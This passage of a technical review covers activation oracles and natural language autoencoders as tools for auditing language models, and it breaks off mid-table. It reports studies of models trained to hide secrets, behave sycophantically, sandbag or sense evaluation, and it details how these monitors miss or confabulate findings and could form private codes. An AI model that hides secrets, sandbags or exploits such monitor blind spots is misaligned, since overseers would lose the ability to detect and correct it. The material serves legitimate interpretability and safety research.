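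Cywiński and colleagues had two other kinds of secret-keeping model. One kind adapted its answers to the user's gender while denying that it knew the user's gender, and the oracle again did better than the earlier methods. The other, based on Llama 3.3 70B, received a hidden instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, but prompting worked better than either. Anyone who saw the prompt could also have decoded the instruction, so this test provides less evidence about privileged information.

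### Facts and bad advice added by fine-tuning

On PersonaQA, the open models' accuracy was about 5% without training and rose as the researchers added training tasks. The extra tasks made no clear difference for Claude Haiku 3.5.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained six models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. Such training sometimes makes a model misbehave much more broadly, for example by recommending self-harm. For each model, they gave the original and fine-tuned versions a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then subtracted one version's activations from the other's. The oracle received only the difference and described "what is happening in this text". An agent built on GPT-5 read ten of these descriptions and wrote a hypothesis about what the model had learned.

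The hypotheses scored an average of 2 out of 5, the same as with an existing method that needed separate tuning and slightly better than with prompting alone. A score of 2 means the agent identified roughly the right subject, such as finance, but did not notice that the advice was bad. Only one of the six models showed much broad misbehavior, so there was little else to find in the others. The oracle identified the subject of the fine-tuning from an unrelated request, but it did not uncover a misaligned goal.

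### More data and more kinds of data

The researchers compared oracles with different training data on 12 combinations of model and test. Training on all three tasks gave the best result in ten, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, they trained two oracles for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each. The one that included context prediction did better on most tests, even though it was trained on fewer questions and answers. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

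According to the paper, the oracle often guesses wrong, and it answers even when its confidence is low because it wasn't trained to express doubt. It also doesn't explain how it reached an answer. Simpler methods may work as well on everyday problems. In one informal trial, Qwen3-8B made three factual errors in describing the film *Her*. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were errors, but asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions worked about as well.

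Anthropic adds that an oracle may be so capable that it draws inferences the model has not made. For example, a model's activation might contain several clues about a user that the model has not put together. An oracle trained to guess where people come from might combine the clues itself and report that the model thinks the user is Irish. That belief would be a confabulation. A linear probe is less likely to make this mistake because it can do little computation of its own.

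### Trying oracles on realistic problems

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released oracles on models that nobody had trained to keep a secret. They did the work at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, mostly with Qwen3-32B. They designed three tasks on which recovering the nearby text would not help:

- **Predicting a number.** Qwen read an arithmetic problem, and the oracle had to say what number it was about to write. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12", whether the right answer was −8,369 or 138.
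- **Detecting sycophancy.** Qwen changed its verdict on a moral dilemma to match the user's stated preference, and its chain of thought justified the new verdict without mentioning the user. The oracle had to tell these cases from ordinary ones.
- **Noticing missing information.** Qwen worked on problems that lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The oracle had to say whether information was missing.

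For sycophancy, the researchers measured the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The oracle's best score was 0.60, while a probe scored 0.77. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because there were only 20 prompts and the researchers tested the probe on the same examples they had used to train it.

The test for missing information was the best controlled. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", in Qwen's work on complete problems. They inserted the same phrases into its work on the incomplete versions, so the tokens were identical but the situation was different. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

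The oracle may not be responsible for all of these failures. Qwen might not have computed −8,369 before starting to write, and the activations at a neutral phrase might not encode that a fact is missing. A probe could have tested both possibilities. But the oracle also failed to predict the answer to 1 + 1, which Qwen must have been able to compute.

Even when the oracle gave an answer, the answer was hard to use. Of 77 answers about Qwen's reasoning, 49% were too generic to be wrong, such as the claim that the model was "uncertain about its calculations". More specific answers were often confabulations. When Qwen was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle answered that Qwen was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

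The team also asked the oracle why Qwen was about to reconsider a step in its reasoning. Only about 10% of 2,300 attempts produced a correct and specific answer. That fell to 5% after they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. In 15 cases, they then changed an earlier part of the reasoning but not the tokens that the oracle read. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of them, each time by repeating a keyword from just before those tokens.

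The oracle could also answer from its own knowledge. It was built from Qwen, and when the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor, it did at least as well without activations as with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later version of the report, recommends repeating every test without activations as a standard check.

The oracle did detect when the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, before the model's text visibly changed. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that fine-tuned models are easy for the oracle because fine-tuning, like steering, may add much the same vector to every activation. When they offered four possible reasons for a model's change of mind, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the tokens. The test had 15 questions, so the difference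 is about three answers.

### Building better oracles

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), mentored by Karvonen and Nanda, tried to fix these problems. They blamed much of the vagueness on LatentQA's data, which includes questions about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, so an oracle trained on them learns to guess.

They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations for that text. They also trained the oracle on text the target model had written itself, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the added activations.

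Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of 11 tests, to measure the effect of these changes. Some, such as the secret word, missing information and number prediction tests, come from earlier work. Others check whether an answer is specific, whether it names the right subject, and whether it changes when the same tokens come from a different context. Scores are adjusted so that guessing gets 0. The original recipe scored 0.244, the new questions alone raised this to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal, but say the oracle is much more pleasant to use.

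They also found that some of the earlier failures came from how researchers scored the answers. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle's written answers were at chance, with an accuracy of 0.50, but comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. The oracle generally gave "Yes" a higher probability in sycophantic cases than in the others, but not high enough to write it. Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUCs, so this explains their result only if they calculated them from the written answers. The two teams also used models of different sizes.

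The number of activations also matters. On questions about why a model was about to reconsider, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. With 50, it outscored an ordinary copy of the model that had read the full text. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer recipe that supplies activations from every layer.

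It is unclear how much even the improved oracles get from activations that they couldn't get from text. The test with identical tokens rules out reading only those tokens, but the oracle might still recover earlier text from traces in the activations. In an early experiment, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks with the preceding text in place of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They weren't confident enough in this result to present it as strong evidence. If it holds up, an oracle would give a monitor little that the transcript doesn't, though it could still show which activations contain a piece of information.

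### Secrets the oracle fails to write down

Torrielli and colleagues used the secret-word test again, asking four oracles 6,000 questions each. They compared each oracle's written answer with the word, out of the 20 possible words, to which it assigned the highest probability.

| Target model | Written answer correct | Choice from 20 words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
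| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% |

In nearly all of its wrong written answers, the oracle named none of the 20 words. It wrote "secret", "password" or "yes" instead, often copying a word from the question. Even in these cases, it often gave the right word the highest probability of the 20, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret won't have such a list.

An easier precaution is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Bauer and colleagues found that 47% of answers to the secret-word question were correct when the oracle was given a single activation. Among cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94% were correct, but only 19% of cases met that threshold. Asking the oracle how confident it is doesn't work. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 almost every time.

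Training can also make an oracle miss a secret. For *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on activations from models that were already hiding a word. In the condition with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, one trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and one trained on the same model it was reading named it 35% of the time. A probe could still find the word inside that last oracle, so the oracle had received the information but did not use it in its answer. Perhaps it learned to ignore something that was present in every training example and never helped it answer. A company that trains an oracle on its finished model might therefore teach it to overlook the trait that an audit is meant to find.

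### When the question supplies the answer

Suppose a researcher asks an oracle whether a model refused a request out of ethical concern. The question already contains a plausible explanation, so the oracle can answer yes even if it can't read the activation. If the researcher asks why the model refused, the oracle has to produce a reason, but the question still reveals that the model refused.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 on LatentQA's data and found that simple rewordings of a question changed scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. In a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly, they could ask "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" An oracle also invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names for a request about bypassing electronic locks,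 claiming that users chose "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in people's minds. The researchers note that their simple training, with one narrow set of questions, probably made both problems worse.

They argue that an unprompted description is therefore better evidence than an answer to a question. Their example is a model that thought a user writing in English was a native Russian speaker. If a description mentions Russian when nobody has asked about it, the mention is hard to explain as a guess. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian could easily guess "yes".

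Invented numbers can illustrate what each approach offers. Suppose the researcher initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the model represents the user as Russian.

| Result | How often, if the model does | How often, if it does not | Chance that it does, given the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle answers "yes" | 90% | 45% | 10% |
| Oracle answers "no" | 10% | 55% | 1% |
| Description mentions Russian | 30% | 1% | 61% |
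| Description does not mention it | 70% | 99% | 4% |

This oracle says "yes" so readily that a "yes" is weak evidence, though a "no" is informative. When the description mentions Russian unprompted, the chance that the model represents it rises from 5% to 61%. But the description leaves out Russian in 70% of the cases where the model does represent it, so an omission is weak evidence that it is absent. Being able to ask is a real advantage for someone who needs to know about one particular thing, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. It doesn't help with things that nobody thinks to ask about, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought of a question that revealed the Russian example.

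Researchers can reduce the influence of a question's wording by asking the same question about many activations and comparing the answers. If the oracle answers "yes" for 45% of ordinary conversations and 90% of suspicious ones, the wording can't explain the difference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a version of this for the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The researchers ask it with the two options in both orders, because the oracle may favour the last option, and average how strongly it prefers one to the other. But an oracle could still recover enough of the text to detect that the conversation looks like a test, and answer "evaluation" regardless of what the model believed.

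## Natural language autoencoders: describing an activation so that it can be rebuilt

LatentQA and activation oracles depend on questions whose answers researchers already know. Nobody knows the correct description of an arbitrary activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second model, the *reconstructor*, to rebuild the activation from each description. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have carried information about them. The researchers call the verbalizer and reconstructor together a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). Like an SAE, it learns to reproduce its input from an internal code, but its code is a few hundred words of English.

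### From activation to text and back

A round trip through an NLA works as follows:

1. The researchers run the target model on a text and copy the activation *h* at one token, typically from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They rescale it to length 1.
2. They multiply *h* by a fixed constant and put it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of the numbers for one token. The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model, and its prompt asks for four or five snippets of text that describe the vector.
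3. The reconstructor reads the description but never sees *h* or the original text. It is a copy of the target model without the layers that come after the one *h* was taken from.
4. A learned linear map converts the reconstructor's activation at its last token into a rebuilt activation, *ĥ*.

The reconstructor only has to produce an activation for that one layer, so it doesn't need the later layers. In kitft's public collection *NLA Models*, the verbalizer for Llama 3.3 70B has 71 billion parameters and the reconstructor has 47 billion.

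The loss *L* is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The *fraction of variance explained* (FVE) compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) from a text about Dallas and (0, 1) from a text about Oakland. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing that average every time gives a squared error of 0.5. If the reconstructor turns the Dallas description into (0.96, 0.28), the squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. If it turns the Oakland description into (0.6, 0.8), the squared error is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. The average error is 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52.

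An FVE of 1 would mean perfect reconstruction, and a negative FVE would mean the reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. The score weights each part of the activation by how much it varies, which may not match how much it matters to a reader. If a model's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for only a tiny part of the variance, a description could omit it and still score well.

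### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression. The researchers know which activation the reconstructor should produce from each description, so they can calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the error and adjust the parameters to reduce it.

This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because it picks one word at a time, and there is no way to calculate the effect of changing "Dallas" slightly towards "Oakland". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. In their NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each. Training then makes the descriptions that led to more accurate reconstructions more likely. If "a city in Texas" led to an error of 0.08 and "a place name" to an error of 0.80, the verbalizer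 would become more likely to mention Texas.

Both models train on the same batch of descriptions, so the verbalizer learns to write for a reconstructor that is also changing, while the reconstructor learns to interpret the verbalizer's current descriptions.

The reward is minus the logarithm of the error. The researchers added the logarithm because a few activations in Gemma 3 27B were far longer than the rest and produced huge errors. Rescaling every activation to length 1 has since solved that problem. In informal trials, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave better-written descriptions at the same FVE.

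### Why the text could become unreadable or false

The reward depends only on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. If the verbalizer wrote "teapot" whenever an activation represented Texas, and the reconstructor learned to turn "teapot" back into that activation, the pair would earn full reward with a private code. A false sentence could also earn as much reward as a true one if the reconstructor had learned which activation it indicated.

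The verbalizer could also use input inversion, which means recovering the original text and writing it out as the description. The reconstructor is built from the target model's own layers, so a copy of the text would help it get back to nearly the same internal state. Such a description would be readable but useless to anyone who already had the text. Descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and many training texts are longer, so the verbalizer can't copy those texts in full, but NLAs do sometimes quote whole sentences from the input.

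In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now prevent this with a *warm start*, a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They cut texts off at random points, record the target model's activation at the last remaining token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each shortened text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

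Claude's instructions for each summary are to name the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text stops. One text about Korean history broke off in the middle of a title, at "Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude noted the formal style of a historical chronicle, the move to the events of the following day and the need to complete the name "Joseon".

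The warm start alone usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from the style it learned in the warm start. Šekrst and Geld explain that the penalty compares the verbalizer's next-token probabilities with those it gave just after the warm start. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Andreas and colleagues also used to compare listeners' beliefs. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer gave "teapot" a probability of 0.1% at some point in a description, and the trained one gives it 50%. That word alone would add 0.5 × log(0.5/0.001), or about 3.1, to the divergence. The private code would have to improve reconstruction by enough to outweigh this addition.

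Further training raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding roughly the same amount. The descriptions keep the format of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs under bold headings.

They also become more informative on five tests where the researchers could predict what an activation should contain. Some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they can't show that an NLA conveys privileged information, but they are useful for comparing NLAs.

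A higher FVE does not reliably mean a better description either. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models throughout training, yet scored highest on four of the five tests. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B. Over the first 100 training steps, the descriptions got better at conveying when a book was written and how the model was solving a mathematics problem. They then got worse at both while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers attribute this to the descriptions replacing information that does little for reconstruction with information that helps it more.

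### What the verbalizer inherits from Claude

Claude writes its summaries from the text, without seeing the activation. The warm start therefore trains the verbalizer to behave like the human simulator in the SmartVault example, except that it imitates what Claude, rather than a person, would conclude from the text. Reinforcement learning may move the verbalizer towards describing what the activation represents, but the drift penalty pulls it back towards Claude's idea of what a language model thinks about.

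Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this "inevitably introduces unknown biases". To limit them, they mostly used ordinary text like that on web pages, and only about 5% of the NLAs' training texts came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. Claude has to guess only how a model would continue a web page, but for a conversation it would also have to guess what an AI assistant was privately thinking. Its preconceptions about AI assistants could then end up in the verbalizer. The researchers did not study the biases carefully, but Zhang and Turner (2026) later did in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. They had Claude write deliberately false summaries, which reduced the final FVE only from 0.70 to 0.68.

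### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Researchers can edit an NLA's descriptions, which gives them a way to test the descriptions by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku already represented "rabbit" as a candidate word at the line break. The NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activation at the same point also mentioned a rabbit several times.

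The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers subtracted the original's activation from the edited one's to get a vector Δ. They rescaled Δ to *α* times the length of the model's real activation at the line break and added it to that activation.

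Using the difference Δ instead of inserting the rebuilt activation itself cancels out errors the reconstructor makes identically for both versions, so Δ mainly reflects the edit.

When *α* was 0.5 or more, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One edited couplet ended with "a ferocious mouse". The researchers report that the steering worked only about half the time and that some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

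The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a vector with a predictable effect on Opus. It also fits the idea that Opus had planned a rhyme before it began the second line, since the researchers changed only the activation at the line break. But adding a "mouse" vector might make a model more likely to write "mouse" even if it had not planned a rhyme, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain their result.

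The steering also tests the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. The researchers chose the word "mouse" themselves, and the reconstructor would have produced a similar vector if they had written both descriptions by hand. And the test covers only the claims they edited, so its success doesn't support other claims in the same description, such as the quoted line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

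A stricter version of the test gave mixed results. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus did not change its rhyme. When they did the same with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an NLA trained on the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning, it consistently switched to "mouse". The NLA for Opus may therefore have been trained on a layer that plays only a small part in choosing the rhyme.

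Another experiment addresses the objection about promoting a word. Opus received a system prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers, then a user's request for a random odd number, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered with the resulting vector at a single token of the code. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind. The edit replaced "reward" with "penalty" and named no number for Opus to write, so it must have changed something that affects the choice of number. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

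### Looking for a private code

If the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code in the exact wording of the descriptions, rewording them should destroy it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Removing contradictions and cutting the description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but both changes remove content as well as alter the wording, so the researchers do not count them as evidence of a code.

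These tests would miss a code in which one ordinary concept stood for another. If "teapot" stood for Texas, a French translation would say "théière", and the reconstructor might well still produce the Texas activation. The researchers found that the NLA's descriptions agreed strongly with the SAE features active on the same activations, which makes a wholesale substitution of one subject for another unlikely. But SAE features are often less specific than the descriptions, so a feature for Korean history would fit a description that named the wrong Korean king.

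The quality of the writing declined steadily during training. This is unsurprising, since the reward takes no account of it.

### True themes and false details

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts, including one about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and compared each claim with the text. The percentages below come from Zhang and Turner's summary of Anthropic's results.

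| What the claim is about | Example | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a certain quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were related to the text. One named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source on Korean history that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their general themes rather than relying on individual details. But more than a third of the claims about themes were also false.

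One way the researchers tried to tell which claims to trust was to delete a single claim from a description and measure how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text had a larger effect than deleting unrelated ones. But the differences were too noisy to identify the false claims in any particular description.

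The result also suggests why false details can survive training. Mentioning King Jungjong helps the reconstructor by indicating that the text is about Korean royal history, even if that king never appears in it. The verbalizer may therefore get a higher reward for naming a plausible king than for leaving the name out.

Claims that recurred across descriptions of nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim made at the final token. The result makes sense if the verbalizer invents different details each time it fills a gap, but neighbouring activations have much in common, so a systematic mistake could recur too.

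All of these checks concern claims about the text, so the percentages may not hold for claims that Opus is planning a rhyme or suspects it is being tested.

### Where the false claims come from

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning directly encourages confabulation, because the rate of demonstrably false claims stayed roughly flat while the FVE rose. They would have expected the rate to fall, since true claims contribute more to reconstruction. But Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and saw confabulation increase.

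Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the verbalizer, like an oracle, can draw conclusions that the activation does not contain, because it is a complete language model. They speculate that the risk is smaller than with a model that has the whole text, since the verbalizer receives only one activation.

The warm start probably also contributes. Claude could see the text when it wrote the summaries, and its instructions encouraged it to include examples from the text. The verbalizer has to imitate those summaries from an activation that may not preserve exact names and wording, so it can learn to include quotations without being able to recover the right ones. Bauer and colleagues thought LatentQA's questions had taught oracles to guess in a similar way.

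One remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which another language model checked the verbalizer's claims against the text, and the verbalizer was rewarded for true claims and penalised for false ones. Its checkable claims became substantially more accurate. Its results on other tests suffered little, except that it became worse at reporting concepts the researchers had injected by steering. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward also applies only to claims that someone can check against the text.

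### The cost of a description

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute because reinforcement learning runs on two large models at once. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start.

Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. They also rule out running an NLA on every token a model writes during training, though this might be feasible with probes or SAEs.

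Researchers therefore have to choose which tokens to describe, and can miss the ones that matter. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of many neighbouring activations. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread across tokens. In the secret-word game, the word appeared mostly in descriptions of tokens near the start of the model's reply, and averaging over more tokens diluted it. When the model invented a fact over a longer passage, averaging made the invention easier to detect, until the window extended beyond that passage. Training the NLA on averages as well as single activations reduced the loss from averaging for secret words.

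### Chalnev's cycle-consistent oracles

Slava Chalnev independently developed almost the same method, called *cycle-consistent activation oracles*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of while writing their paper. The name comes from machine translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should be close to the original. The methods differ mainly in the warm start. According to Lek and colleagues, Chalnev used LatentQA-style questions and the prediction of nearby tokens, while Anthropic used Claude's summaries.

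Denamganaï reports that in early results, the rebuilt activation was closest to the correct original, out of 1,000 candidates, 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this to show mainly that activations could be rebuilt from their descriptions, "not that the descriptions are good". Linear probes on the same activations classified the texts better than a language model that read the descriptions.

The descriptions often had the right structure but the wrong details. For a problem in which Alice gave apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, the descriptions never contained the exact answer, although a probe could read its first digit from the activation every time. So the activation held at least part of the answer, but the verbalizer did not put it into words.

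## Whether rebuilding an activation shows that its description is true

An NLA's training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the right activation, but readers want to know what that activation represents and how the model is using it. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify a state without correctly explaining it. They compare this to a witness's description that lets the police pick out the right suspect but doesn't include what the suspect did that night.

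### Identifying a state and explaining it

Their main example is a state that is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". Consider three descriptions of it:

- The state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news.
- The state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately".
- The state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is estimating the reader's social class.

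Suppose the model is softening bad news. The list of words may already contain all the information the reconstructor needs, in which case all three descriptions score the same. If the extra clause does change the rebuilt activation, its effect on the score depends only on whether the activation moves closer to the original, and a false clause could move it closer as well as a true one. A researcher could distinguish the three descriptions by strengthening or weakening the state, because only the claim about bad news predicts what the model will do in response.

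A good score does not guarantee a true explanation, but the two may still be related. A model's activations may differ between softening bad news and quoting an apology. If the verbalizer mentions softening only when the model is doing it, mentioning it helps the reconstructor, and training will reward it. But a verbalizer that wrote "estimating the reader's social class" in exactly the same cases would earn the same reward. Only the warm start and the drift penalty push the verbalizer to use words with their ordinary meaning.

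Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed Opus 4.6's rhyme, so one might argue that the words must have meant something. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word made the reconstructor produce a different activation, and that we learn what that activation does from the steering experiment, not from the reconstruction score.

They also reinterpret the experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims. True claims mattered more to reconstruction than false ones, but false claims related to the subject also mattered more than unrelated false ones. The reconstructor may therefore have been responding to how closely a claim related to the subject rather than to whether it was true.

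### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims, using the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Another language model changed one specific claim in a description to a false alternative and left the rest alone. In a description of a text on Korean history, for example, it might replace one king's name with another's. The reconstructor then rebuilt the activation from both versions, and Dingeto compared their scores:

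score = (cos(ĥ, h) − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

Here cos(ĥ, h) is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and the original activation, and c₀ is the average similarity between rebuilt activations and unrelated ones. A score of 0 means the rebuilt activation is no more similar to the original than an average unrelated pair would be, and a score of 1 means a perfect match.

The original descriptions had an average reconstruction score of 0.84. Flipping a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of 1,517 claims. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. Almost any specific claim could therefore have been false without noticeably lowering the score.

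The true share is probably higher than 2.1%, because the test misses many claims that matter. In a control with a topic that the activation was known to contain, the method detected the topic only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives 7.5%, but this is only a rough estimate because the control differed from the main test. The test could also miss claims that a description repeats. If a description mentions Korea in three places, changing one leaves the reconstructor with the other two.

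Careless editing inflates the share of claims that seem to matter. The first editing model Dingeto tried often rewrote more than the one claim it was meant to change, which made that share look about seven times as large. The model that replaced it made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

Changes to the whole description show what the reconstructor does rely on:

| Change to the description | Score |
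|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

Reconstruction needs the content words, but not the exact ones, so it seems to depend mostly on the general subject of the text. Probes can read few details from the activations. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, linear probes scored about 6% on specific facts and 18% on the general subject. The verbalizer therefore often names details that it probably can't read from the activation, and getting them wrong rarely lowers the reconstruction score.

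Dingeto tried to fix this by rewarding the verbalizer for claims that reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. The verbalizer had changed what the reward counted by merging and rearranging its sentences.

### Choosing between two accounts of the same activation

Denamganaï explains this insensitivity by treating training and oversight as different referential games. During training, the reconstructor gets one description and rebuilds one activation, with no alternatives to rule out. Someone overseeing a model has to decide which of several competing accounts is right, for example whether a user is asking about trademark or copyright compliance. The verbalizer isn't given these alternatives when it writes a description, and its reward never depended on excluding them.

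To test this, Denamganaï applied the released Qwen2.5-7B checkpoint to real chatbot conversations, treating the verbalizer's description of each activation as the true account. The reconstructor turned this account and a rival account into activations, and the account whose activation was closer to the real one won. This should favour the NLA, because a human reader cannot see the real activation and did not train alongside the verbalizer.

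The true account of a conversation won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations, with eight comparisons for each of 40 conversations. It won only 60.2% of comparisons against copies of itself in which one claim had been made false. The 60.2% figure comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with chance.

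True claims may still have a slight advantage. Rivals with more false claims gave similar results, 56% to 64%, while swapping words without deliberately making a claim false gave 48% to 51%. But the study is too small to confirm this.

The geometry helps explain why one false word barely increases the error. The rebuilt activation is already about 22 degrees away from the real one. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly 90 degrees, the new error would be about √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees. The measured increase for rival descriptions with one false claim was also 0.06 degrees, compared with almost 24 degrees for a description of another conversation. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to harmless rewording than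 to a false claim.

The test is weak because it assumes the original description is true. If the user asked about patents but the description mentions trademarks, replacing "trademark" with "copyright" swaps one false claim for another, and there is no reason to expect the original to reconstruct the activation better. Such swaps could be common, because Lek and colleagues judged 93% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA to be unsupported or contradicted, although they used different texts. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well reconstruction can separate true claims from false ones when the original description is true.

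### Private codes in toy models

Reconstruction can also depend on a false claim. Dingeto found this in small language models trained on stories from a template. Each story had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, so the correct description was always known. Dingeto took the activation after the object, before the model had read the activity or the ending.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later juggled and found a bead. The NLA described it as "A story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror", in which she then paints and finds a shell. This description scored 0.94. The last column shows how much the score fell when Dingeto replaced each word.

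| Word in the description | Correct word | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
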